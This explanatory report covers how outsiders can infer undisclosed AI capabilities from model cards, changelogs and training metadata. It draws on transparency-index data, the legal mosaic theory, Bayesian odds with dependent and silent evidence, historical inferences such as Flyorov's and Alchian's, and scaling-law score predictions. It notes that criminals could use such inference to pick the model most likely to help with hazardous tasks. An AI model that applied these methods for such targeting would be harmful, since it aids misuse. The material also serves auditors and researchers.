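# Inferring undisclosed AI capabilities from model cards, changelogs and training metadata

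## What developers publish, what they withhold, and what can be inferred

When a company releases an AI language model, it also publishes documents and files from which readers may learn the model's size, training data cutoff, price and scores on standard tests. Most of this information looks harmless, and researchers, customers and regulators depend on it. Companies also withhold a good deal. A model may have capabilities that its developer never tested, tested but left out of the public documents, or showed only to a few partners.

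An undisclosed capability is something a model can do that its developer has not made public. Release metadata are the published facts about a model other than its weights and outputs, such as its size, data sources, dates, version notes and licence. How much an outsider can infer about undisclosed capabilities from metadata depends on what developers publish and on what kind of conclusion the outsider wants to draw.

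### Some vocabulary

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts to improve those predictions. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index survey, the largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the leading laboratories have stopped reporting theirs.

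A tokenizer splits text into pieces, called tokens, before the model processes it. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Developers typically build the tokenizer before the main training by running an algorithm that collects frequent strings of characters from a sample of text, so the tokenizer depends on that sample. The token count is the amount of training text measured in tokens, and for leading models it is in the tens of trillions.

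Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, the usual designs take about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 6.3 × 10²⁴. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities (compute, parameters and tokens) can estimate the third, so a developer that withholds only one may hide less than it intended.

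Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its answer. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models from 2025. Developers released 45 of them through an API, the most common route, and released 80 without their training code.

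### What comes with a release

The best-known document is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a structured summary of a model's intended use, test conditions, performance and limits. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, call their longer versions system cards. *MetaGAI* (2026) describes the data card as the model card's counterpart for datasets, covering where the data came from, how the developer collected it and whom it represents.

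| Item | What it is for | What it usually contains |
|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | Informing users and regulators about tests and limits | Scores, intended uses, known failures, safeguards |
| Technical report | Explaining the methods to other researchers | Architecture, data sources, token count, hardware, where the developer shares them |
| Changelog | Warning customers that behaviour or functions will change | Dates, version names, new features, fixes, retirements |
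| Configuration file | Letting software load the weights correctly | Number and width of layers, vocabulary size |
| Tokenizer file | Turning a user's text into tokens | The whole vocabulary, including reserved markers |
| Price list | Charging customers, mostly per million tokens | Separate rates for text going in and coming out |
| Context length | Telling users how much text the model can take in at once | One number, in tokens |
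| Training-data summary | Answering legal, copyright and privacy questions | Broad types of source, languages, cut-off date |

Few releases include all of these materials. Developers of closed models don't need to publish a configuration file, because customers never load the weights, but some publish a tokenizer so that customers can predict their bills. The law requires developers to document some of the rest. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, summarises the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as setting documentation duties on model identification, training data and computing resources.

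### How much developers disclose

The main measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have run since 2023. They check each company's flagship model against 100 indicators and award one point for each indicator that the disclosed information satisfies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) covers 13 companies, whose average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

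The fall in the average score is partly due to changes in the index itself. For 2025 the team wrote 55 new indicators, reworked 36 and left nine unchanged, and it deliberately made several of them stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's own summary, includes this caveat in its comparison. The mix of companies also changed. Four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, and without them the 2025 average would be about 49. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 percent of the firms contacted agreed to submit their own reports, down from 74 percent. In 2024 those reports had disclosed much information that was not public before.

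Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ operations) but not in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. A better test of the trend holds the criteria fixed. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) does this by applying 24 of the index's indicators to 41 open releases from 17 model families. Across 24 pairs of successive releases, the later release scored lower in 11, higher in six and the same in seven, with 38 disclosures lost and 28 gained. That is a modest decline, in a sample that Islam and Zaman chose themselves and do not present as complete. The older report containing a "lost" disclosure is usually still online, so an outsider can read it and guess that the newer model uses the same methods, though that guess may be wrong.

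No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared yet. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian press report of 13 October, still treats the 2025 scores as current. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) is the journal printing of the 2025 edition.

For inferring capabilities, which facts are missing matters more than the average score. Companies earned 69 percent of the available points on how they release models, and all 13 publish a changelog. They earned 15 percent on the properties of training data and 26 percent on compute. Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute of the final training run. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Developers have withheld such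 details for a few years, and *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 already left out architecture, parameter count, hardware and training compute. Wan and colleagues add that developers disclose the least about compute for the models estimated to have used the most.

Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, which helps market them, but only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. A flagship model's ordinary abilities are therefore mostly public, and an undisclosed capability would most likely be a dangerous one.

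Open-weight models are easier to study, with limits. In Islam and Zaman's sample, 37 of the 41 releases gave the size of the training data, compared with five of the 13 flagship models in the index. Only two of the 41 met the criterion for training compute, but readers can estimate compute for some of the others, whose reports gave hours of processor time or a compute budget and failed only because they lacked detail about the method or the training stage. A few projects also publish training code and data, and these averaged 16 points out of 24, compared with five for releases that were only open-weight. They are not the best-known models, though. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

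Research on why developers withhold information mostly gives commercial and legal reasons. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits over training data, the competitive value of computing infrastructure, and the liability that published risk results might create. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) adds the cost of writing documentation and the fear of exposing training methods. Given these reasons, and because nearly all frontier developers withhold their models' size and data, silence about either is poor evidence of a hidden ability.

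### Scattered documents, cheap collection

Developers' published documentation is inconsistently organised. Mamirov and colleagues examined the documentation of five frontier models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, and found 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 headings, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight.

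Technical papers often disclose more about a model than its card does. *ES-Trace* (2026) audited 26 code-writing models on 14 topics that the standards for model and dataset cards address, and found that the papers disclosed more than the cards on ten of them. For example, Hugging Face has a field for carbon emissions, which depend on energy use and therefore give some indication of compute. The field was blank on all 26 cards, though several papers discussed emissions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found no meaningful association between the popularity of open models and the depth of their documentation. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) studied machine-readable inventories of models' components and found that nearly all had the fields that identify the model, while the fields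 drawn from model cards had the largest gaps.

Scattered documentation used to protect developers a little because someone had to read it all, but it protects them less now that language models can do much of the reading. Mamirov and colleagues built a pipeline in which language models search for public documents and vote on how complete they are. It covered 50 models for under three dollars in total. Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their own researchers on six companies. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on eight. It did worse on training data and compute, which matter most for inferring capabilities and are buried in a few long documents. Experts also had to remove findings that only looked relevant.

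The two projects also disagree widely on xAI, which gets 14 out of 100 in the index and around 80 percent in the Atlas, so their scores need careful reading. The Atlas covers later documents and gives 45 percent of its weight to safety evaluations and critical risks and 15 percent to training data, whereas the index reserves 34 of its 100 points for data, compute and other inputs. A company can write at length about refusals and jailbreaks while publishing almost nothing that would help someone estimate the model's size.

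### Three targets and three strengths of conclusion

An undisclosed ability is easiest for outsiders to identify in a released model, because anyone with access can test for it. Metadata can help testers decide what to look for. If the metadata suggest that a model learned from a lot of text in a minor language, for example, a tester can give it tasks in that language. A failed test does not prove that the model lacks the ability, because elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, takes skill and time.

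The capabilities of a restricted version are harder to infer. Developers often give a model to selected partners before releasing it publicly, or instead of doing so. Wan and colleagues quote Google as saying that it starts with internal tests, moves on to trusted outside testers, and then opens the model to a small part of its user base. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed figures on who gets special access. An outsider can test the public version but has to guess how the restricted one differs. It may be the same weights with fewer refusals, or a different model.

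Outsiders cannot test an internal model's outputs, and often there is no model card to read. They have only indirect evidence from facts about the model's predecessors, the roadmaps that nine of the 13 companies publish, and accidental disclosures. Release statistics tend to group models that only the developer can use with models that selected partners can also use, as Stanford HAI's "unreleased" category does.

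Conclusions also differ in strength. Identifying a capability means concluding that a model can do a particular thing. Bounding it means placing it above, below or between certain levels, such as a score between 50 and 65 on a test. Ranking models means concluding only that one is more likely than another to have the capability, or has more of it.

Ranking models can be done with the weakest evidence. It requires a proxy, an observable quantity that varies with the hidden one, and this is usually training compute. Bounding a capability also requires a known margin of error, so someone must have checked earlier predictions against real scores on models similar enough to the new one. Identifying a specific ability requires evidence that would be surprising if the model lacked it. Size and price rarely qualify, since a model without the ability could easily have the same size and price. The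 difficulty therefore ranges from ranking released open models by general ability, which is easiest, to identifying one dangerous skill in an internal model.

### Who would draw such inferences

A company wants to know how far ahead a competitor is and how it got there. A state wants to know the same about foreign laboratories, and perhaps which of them is worth stealing from. Criminals want to know which available model is most likely to help them. Auditors want to know whether a developer's tests covered the abilities its model probably has, and journalists want to know whether the developer's public statements are accurate.

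Auditors, regulators, criminals and states can all read the same documents and reach the same conclusion. Suppose someone works out that a widely available model is probably much better at a hazardous task than its card suggests. An auditor can take this to the developer, who can run the missing tests and tighten the safeguards, but a criminal can use it to choose which model to try. A rough ranking may be enough for the criminal, who loses little by trying the top candidate and moving on, while a regulator who wants to restrict a product needs evidence that comes much closer to establishing what it can do. If the model is internal, the conclusion is less useful to an ordinary criminal, who has no access to it, but a state with good hackers might get some.

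Withholding facts also creates a burden, because without adequate documentation, as *MÖVE* points out, the work of assessing risk moves from the provider to the institution that adopts the model. Eight of the 13 companies in the index described how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other facts. Wan and colleagues believe that this level of openness reduces security little or not at all. But they judged one kind of fact by itself, and judging each fact separately misses the mosaic effect, in which pieces that are harmless on their own disclose something sensitive once a reader combines them.

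## How harmless facts combine into a sensitive conclusion

The mosaic effect, or mosaic theory, comes from American intelligence work, and judges and lawyers have argued about it for more than fifty years. Their cases show how harmless facts can combine to reveal something sensitive, and how easily officials can apply the idea too broadly.

### The mosaic effect in American law

Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969 and planned a book about it. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order that made him submit his writing to the agency before publishing it. The judges reasoned that the importance of one item often depends on many others, so a detail that looks trivial to an outsider may matter a great deal to someone who knows the context. They concluded that courts are badly placed to review what the government classifies. Marchetti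 could repeat what was already public, but he could not confirm something just because the press had speculated about it, since readers would know that he was in a position to know. Judge Craven agreed with the result but refused to rule out judicial review altogether.

In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the D.C. Circuit wrote that intelligence gathering was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War wanted the National Security Agency (NSA) to say whether it had intercepted their international messages. They argued that a yes or no would reveal nothing about the agency's methods. The court called this naive. A foreign organisation that had exchanged messages with several of the plaintiffs could compare those whose messages the NSA had acquired with those whose messages it had not, and work out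 which circuits the agency was monitoring.

The argument soon appeared in cases under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records unless one of nine exemptions applies. In *Arieff v. Department of the Navy*, a requester wanted the total quantities of each drug that the Navy had supplied to the doctor who treats members of Congress. The records named no patients, but the trial court let the Navy withhold them in 1982 because a reader who knew what each drug treats might learn intimate facts about the patients, according to a Department of Justice digest of the ruling. In 1983, the appeals court held that a mere possibility of exposing someone's illness was not enough to justify withholding the records.

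The best-known dispute followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Investigators interviewed more than a thousand people and detained many of them, over 700 on immigration charges. Civil liberties groups asked for the names of the detainees and their lawyers, and for the dates and places of arrest. The trial judge ordered the release of the detainees' names, partly because terrorist groups probably already knew which of their members were in custody, but let the government withhold the dates and places, which would help anyone looking for patterns. The judge refused to consider what the whole list of names would reveal, holding that the exemption for law enforcement records required assessing each disclosure by itself. In *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003), the D.C. Circuit overturned the disclosure order by two votes to one and let the government withhold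 everything.

### The objection that it can justify anything

David Pozen, then a student at Yale Law School, published the standard criticism of this reasoning in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. In WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, a radio interview from that year, he accepted that a harmless fact can become dangerous in the context of others, but objected that the reasoning has a "limitless character", since an official can apply it to almost any fact. It is also nearly impossible to rebut, because the official need not say which adversary would combine the fact with which others. Pozen thought agencies would be tempted to use it when their other grounds for secrecy were weak. His worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government used the theory to close a whole class of deportation hearings without examining what each hearing might reveal.

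Pozen agreed that requesters had beaten the mosaic theory only once under FOIA, in *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, where a reporter wanted summary statistics on the FBI's use of delayed-notice search warrants. His count seems to exclude *Arieff*, which concerned privacy, not security. Charles Davis, who studies government secrecy, told Defense Media Network that a growing range of agencies were relying on the theory. Jaffer (2010) points out in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of how information works, but that people usually offer it as an argument for doing something, such as withholding a document.

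The Department of Justice replied in its *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2003), filed when the civil liberties groups asked the Supreme Court to take the detainee case. It argued that a complete list would give terrorist organisations a roadmap of the investigation, showing where investigators were concentrating, whom they had not detained, and where and when they had made no arrests. Officials could not safely clear each name once and for all, it said, because a detainee's importance could change as the investigation developed. It also argued that the officials running the investigation could predict the harm better than judges could.

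This is a better argument than a general appeal to unknown adversaries, because it is specific about the pieces of information, who would read them and what that reader would conclude. Its weak point was the evidence. Judge Tatel, who dissented, found that the government had not shown that all the detainees had any link to terrorism, and he would have required a more specific explanation. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Court Allows Secret Arrests* (2003), he accepted that the government might legitimately withhold some names and places of arrest. He was more worried about the precedent. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Court withholds detainee names in 'deference' to agency expertise* quotes his warning that such deference "drastically diminishes, if not eliminates" the courts' role in such cases.

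AI developers could misuse the theory in the same way, by refusing to publish anything about a model because someone might combine it with something else. This claim is worth taking seriously only if the developer also estimates, at least roughly, how much more probable the sensitive conclusion would become if the new fact were public.

### The odds calculation

Probability theory supplies a measure of this. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. A fact's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the fact is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines them:

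posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of fact 1 × ratio of fact 2 × ratio of fact 3

The prior odds are the odds before anyone considers the facts, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The multiplication is valid only if the facts are independent given the hypothesis, meaning that for someone who already knew whether the hypothesis was true, learning one fact would not change the probability of the others.

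In an invented example, a model's card reports ordinary scores in mathematics, and an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model is exceptionally good at it. The technical report lists a large archive of mathematical papers among the training data, which is three times as likely if the model has the ability as if it doesn't. The changelog mentions expanded scientific sources, and a newspaper reports that the developer has signed a deal with a scientific publisher. Each of these is twice as likely if the model has the ability. Multiplying the three ratios gives 12, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 12:9, and the probability becomes 12/21, or about 57 percent.

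But the changelog and the newspaper may be describing the same archive as the technical report. If so, they add nothing once the outsider has read the report. Their ratios are then 1 instead of 2, and the odds are 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. An outsider who multiplied all three original ratios would wrongly conclude that the ability is more likely than not. For each new fact, the outsider should estimate how much more probable it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, given the facts already counted. If the changelog and the newspaper each added a little information, with ratios of 1.5 and 1.2 after the report, the probability would be about 38 percent.

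The most common error in this kind of reasoning is probably treating dependent facts as independent, because the facts about one model mostly have a few shared causes. For example, a larger training run raises hardware costs and probably the price, and it may delay the release, so an analyst who finds all three mainly has evidence of one large training run. Journalists also copy from developers and from each other, which produces separate documents with separate dates and no sign of their common origin.

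Professional analysts make this mistake too. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that this belief rested mainly on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. The Defense Department had circulated almost a hundred reports from him, but they deserved little more weight than a single report because they all came from the same source.

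The result also depends heavily on the prior. If only one model in a thousand had the ability, multiplying the odds by the full product of 12 would raise the probability to just 1.2 percent.

### Facts that mean nothing until someone combines them

Dependence can also have the opposite effect, making facts more informative together than their separate likelihood ratios suggest. Suppose each of two facts is true of half the models with a certain ability and half of those without it. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is uninformative by itself. But if both facts are true of 40 percent of the models with the ability and only 10 percent of those without it, together they have a ratio of 4, which raises a prior of 10 percent to 31 percent. A reviewer who checked each fact separately before publication would correctly find nothing wrong with either. Similarly, the rule of thumb for training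 compute gives a token count from compute and parameter count together, but not from either alone.

KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) give a legal version of this distinction in *Beyond Disclosure*. They call a privacy harm compositional if each step in a chain is lawful by itself, each step is necessary for the harm, and the chain carries personal information out of the setting in which someone shared it, against the norms of that setting and with a real effect on the person. They contrast this with cumulative risk, where every step adds some visible danger that a careful reviewer could notice and correct. The mathematics example with ratios of 3, 2 and 2 is cumulative in this sense because each fact is slightly suggestive by itself, while the example with two worthless facts is compositional.

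Their main example is a cancer survivor who has the right under national law not to tell insurers about the past illness. The survivor tells a chatbot about the cancer while its memory feature is on, and later asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot drafts answers that never mention cancer but refer to regular hospital visits and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, processes the form and rates the applicant as a higher risk. The chatbot company's privacy assessment covers the security of its stored memories, and the insurer's covers the accuracy and fairness of its software, so neither company would examine how the chatbot's memories led to the higher risk rating.

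The paper is a normative argument about European law and contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such chains occur. KC and colleagues also concede that a critic could find a fault in one of the steps, for example by arguing that the chatbot's use of the old conversation already breaches the rule that companies must use data only for its original purpose. The third condition doesn't transfer to AI releases, because developers publish model cards for anyone to use, so combining them breaks no norm. The paper is useful for deciding who should do the reviewing. KC and colleagues regard a single company combining its own data as the easier case, since the law already examines it, and find it harder when no company holds all the pieces. Facts about a model are often scattered among its developer, the cloud companies that host it and the partners who test it, so a developer that checks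 only its own documents could miss the combination.

American courts have moved some way towards reviewing combinations case by case. *FBI Can Withhold Sensitive FOIA Processing Records, DC District Court Rules* (Linhorst, 2017) reports a decision about the notes the FBI makes while handling a request. The judge had earlier rejected a policy of withholding nearly all such notes on investigative files, but now allowed the FBI to withhold them in individual cases where a skilled requester could assemble a mosaic. Careful review can still leave much withheld. In a later ruling, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2020), the FBI had checked every document for the mosaic effect, and the court upheld its withholding of a whole category.

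### Inference from silence

The government's point about the people it had *not* detained applies more widely. A complete list makes absence informative, because readers can conclude that anyone missing from it is still free, which they couldn't do if the list were incomplete.

A developer's silence about a test result has a likelihood ratio, like any other fact. Suppose developers with nothing to hide publish a certain result 95 percent of the time, and developers with an embarrassing result publish it 40 percent of the time. The first group is then silent 5 percent of the time and the second 60 percent, a ratio of 12, so silence is as strong evidence as the three facts in the mathematics example combined. If hardly anyone publishes the result, so that the first group is silent 90 percent of the time and the second 95 percent, the ratio is about 1.06, and silence is almost no evidence of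 an embarrassing result.

Silence about training compute is very weak evidence, since few companies in the transparency index disclose it. Nearly all of them publish changelogs and capability tests, so a gap there would be more surprising. A break in a developer's own habit would be the most informative, such as dropping a test it had reported for five releases. Even then, the developer may have dropped it because every recent model gets nearly full marks.

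A government agency that wants its refusals to reveal nothing has to give the same answer whether or not it has records. If it denied having records whenever it had none and declined to answer only when it had some, every refusal would reveal that records existed. This is why the CIA, in the *Phillippi* case that the D.C. Circuit discusses in *Halkin*, refused to confirm or deny that the records existed.

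### Why silence should unravel, and why it often doesn't

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that selective silence should collapse by itself. Suppose every developer knows its model's safety rating, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and can prove it to customers, who want safe models. If all developers stay silent, customers assume the average, 50, so every developer with a higher rating gains by publishing. Customers then assume that the remaining silent developers average 25, so those rated between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too. This repeats until only the developer with the lowest rating has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can assume that any silent developer has the lowest rating.

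This works only if disclosure is free. If publishing cost a developer the equivalent of 10 points, the process would stop at 20. A developer at 20 would net 10 by publishing, and if it stayed silent, customers would also assume 10, the average of the silent group. For AI companies, the commercial and legal costs of disclosure can be high.

Customers must also be sure that the developer has the information. Suppose half of all developers never ran the safety test. Developers with poor results can then hide among those who never tested, and the process stops at about 41. Everyone who tested and scored lower stays silent, and customers assume 41 for the whole silent group, well above the worst rating. Customers often can't be sure of this for dangerous capabilities, because few companies report the results of risk tests at release, and an outsider usually can't tell whether the others ran any.

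The argument also assumes a single audience that knows what the developer wants it to believe. Developers want customers to think their models are powerful and regulators to think they are safe, so a high score on a hazardous task could impress customers but worry regulators. A silent developer might therefore be hiding a high score from regulators or a low one from customers. Finally, the audience has to be suspicious enough of silence. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, players with bad numbers tended to withhold them, and the players who had to guess those numbers guessed too high.

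### Flyorov and the missing physics papers

In 1940 two young Soviet physicists, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, and announced it in an American journal. According to David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, visited the university library in Voronezh early in 1942 to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response. The journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, and the field's leading physicists had stopped publishing in them. He concluded that the Americans had made the research secret because they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme.

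The inference was good because physicists had until then published their fission research openly. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, had reviewed almost a hundred papers on fission in January 1940, when the subject was about a year old. A loss of interest wouldn't explain why papers stopped appearing in such an active field. The silence was indeed deliberate. Leo Szilard and other physicists had campaigned for it, and from 1940 a committee under Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to hold back papers on uranium.

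Another possible explanation was that the war had moved many physicists to radar and other military work, which would also have removed famous names from the journals. The missing names and missing papers were therefore not independent evidence, since people who change jobs stop writing about their old subject. Flyorov also had a high prior because he already believed a bomb was possible.

His conclusion was also more limited than the story suggests. He correctly inferred that there was a secret effort, but he could not have learned from the journals' silence how far the Americans had got. They had no working bomb in April 1942, and no working reactor until that December. Similarly, an outsider who notices that an AI laboratory has stopped publishing on some subject has evidence that people are working on it, but very little evidence of what they have achieved. It is also hard to say how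 much difference Flyorov's letter to Stalin made, because Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on the bomb in the autumn of 1941.

### Alchian and the price of lithium

Armen Alchian was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In 1954 he wanted to know which material fuelled the new hydrogen bomb, and colleagues with access to the secret wouldn't tell him. He drew up a short list of plausible materials, used public directories to find companies that produced them, and compared the companies' share prices. Only one share price had risen sharply, that of a company that produced lithium. Alchian circulated a paper on the result at RAND, and management soon had it withdrawn and destroyed.

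The reasoning assumes that a secret government order raises a small supplier's expected profits, and that people who know or suspect this buy the shares. The share price then becomes a proxy for the secret. This inference works best when the company is small enough for one order to matter, because a large chemical firm could have supplied the same lithium without any visible change in its share price.

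Joseph Newhard repeated the exercise in *The Stock Market Speaks* (2014), using share prices around the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, which used lithium fuel. Shares in the Lithium Corporation of America rose 48 percent within three weeks, ended the month 28 percent up and gained 461 percent over the year, far more than the comparison companies. This supports Alchian's account but is not an independent test of the method, because Newhard already knew the answer. RAND destroyed the original, so nobody can check which companies and dates Alchian used. Small mining shares sometimes double for ordinary commercial reasons, and if investors were buying because newspapers had speculated about lithium, the price rise reflected only that speculation.

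Alchian was also solving an unusually easy problem. He knew that the bomb existed and that its fuel was probably one of about five materials, so he only had to rank them. He could not have used his method to learn how the bomb worked, or whether it existed if the government had kept that secret too.

### The guesses that nobody recorded

People remember Flyorov and Alchian because they were right. Judging their methods only by the cases people remember is survivorship bias. With five candidate materials, a blind guess is correct one time in five. If twenty people had used worthless methods to identify the fuel, about four would have succeeded, and any of them could have explained their success convincingly afterwards. No one knows how many people tried. Even Alchian's success was almost lost along with his paper, and an economist who picked the wrong metal would have had little reason to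 mention it.

The recorded failures suggest that there were many more. German physicists also read American journals and could have noticed the same gap as Flyorov. Yet when the British secretly recorded ten captured German scientists in August 1945, several at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. American security officers made the opposite mistake in 1944, when they investigated the science fiction magazine *Astounding*. A story by Cleve Cartmill described a uranium bomb in such detail that they suspected a leak, but Cartmill and his editor had used scientific papers from before the silence. The Silberman and Robb commission found that, before the Iraq war, analysts who saw no sign of weapons programmes tended to take this as proof of how well Iraq was hiding them. An analyst who counts both evidence and its absence in favour of a hypothesis can't be using likelihood ratios,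 because a fact that raises the odds when present must lower them, at least a little, when absent.

Deliberate tests of how harmless facts combine are rare. The D.C. Circuit's *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* mentions one called Operation Mosaic, which FBI director William Webster described in a 1982 article. The operation examined how requesters could combine harmless records with others released at different times, or with their own knowledge, to expose informants and investigations. Ryan Shapiro, who researches the FBI's use of this mosaic theory, requested the files. In 2019, the court found that the FBI had not adequately explained why three documents containing the operation's name were irrelevant.

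Neither famous case gives a success rate because there is no count of the failures, so nobody can say what likelihood ratio to assign to a missing paper or a rising share price. Measuring a success rate requires writing down predictions before anyone knows the answers and then scoring all of them. Researchers can do this for AI models whose test results are public, though it is too late to do it for the hydrogen bomb.

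## Predicting benchmark scores from documented training facts

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. Thousands of models have public scores on the same benchmarks, so researchers can hide some scores, predict them from what the developers have documented, and measure the error. This gives success rates, which the stories about lithium and fission lack. However, most of the models in these studies are open, and most of the tests measure ordinary skills such as mathematics, reading and programming.

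### From size and tokens to expected performance

A language model's loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. A scaling law is an equation that predicts the loss from the scale of training. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form of it:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

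N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Researchers find the five constants by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to their losses.

In the same symbols, the rule of thumb for training compute is C ≈ 6ND. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 2 7B has about 7 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, so

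C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

which is also Ruan and colleagues' figure for this model. For the loss, one can use the constants that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28):

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.18 + 0.15 = 2.02

A loss of 2.02 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 13 percent. A model ten times larger, trained on the same amount of text, would have a loss of 1.92 and a typical probability of about 15 percent. These losses are only illustrative, because the constants depend on DeepMind's training data and tokenizer, and a later replication revised them.

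A small change in loss can go with a large change in test scores. Meta reported that Llama 2 7B answered about 45 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and that the 70-billion-parameter version answered about 69 percent. As loss falls, scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, staying near the level of guessing at first, then rising steeply, then flattening out near full marks. An outsider who knows only the expected loss still has to find out where the steep part begins, which differs by test.

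*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that one can predict benchmark accuracy directly from training compute, without first predicting the loss. This is most useful to a developer that trains a series of models in the same way. Models from different developers can have very different scores with the same training compute, because their data, designs and training methods differ.

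### Predictions for 92 open models

Many of these choices appear in model cards and papers. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tested how much knowing them improves predictions of benchmark scores. They used papers, blog posts and Hugging Face pages to build a database of 92 open models from 2019 to 2024, with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. They included a model only if its parameter and token counts were both public. They also recorded design details, such as the number of layers and how the model tracks word order, and the percentages of the training text that came from web pages, code, books, reference works and academic papers.

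Many developers had not documented their data mixture, so Liu and colleagues had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 passages from an empty prompt, then classified the passages to get a rough picture of the mixture. Outsiders can use this method only on models they can run.

Liu and colleagues made the predictions with regression trees. A tree sorts models by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a model has more than 10 billion parameters, and predicts one score for each resulting group. The method adds up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. For cross-validation, they divided the models into three groups, fitted the trees on two of them, predicted the scores of the third, and rotated until they had a prediction for every model. They started with only parameters and tokens, then kept adding whichever feature reduced the error most until no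 other feature helped.

They measured success by mean absolute error, the average distance in points between predicted and actual scores. The simplest baseline is a median guess, which predicts that every model will get the median score of the models used for fitting.

| Benchmark | Skill | Median guess | Parameters and tokens | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with five worked examples | General knowledge | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
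| MMLU, without examples | General knowledge | 11.98 | 4.76 | 4.10 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| Lambada | Supplying the last word of a passage | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 |

On MMLU with worked examples, parameter and token counts alone account for about 95 percent of the improvement over guessing the median score. On HumanEval and Lambada they account for about three quarters, and the other facts account for the rest. Programming scores are still hard to predict. The average error on HumanEval is 6.93 points, or about 11 of its 164 problems. TruthfulQA has the smallest errors mainly because most models get similar scores on it, so even guessing the median comes close.

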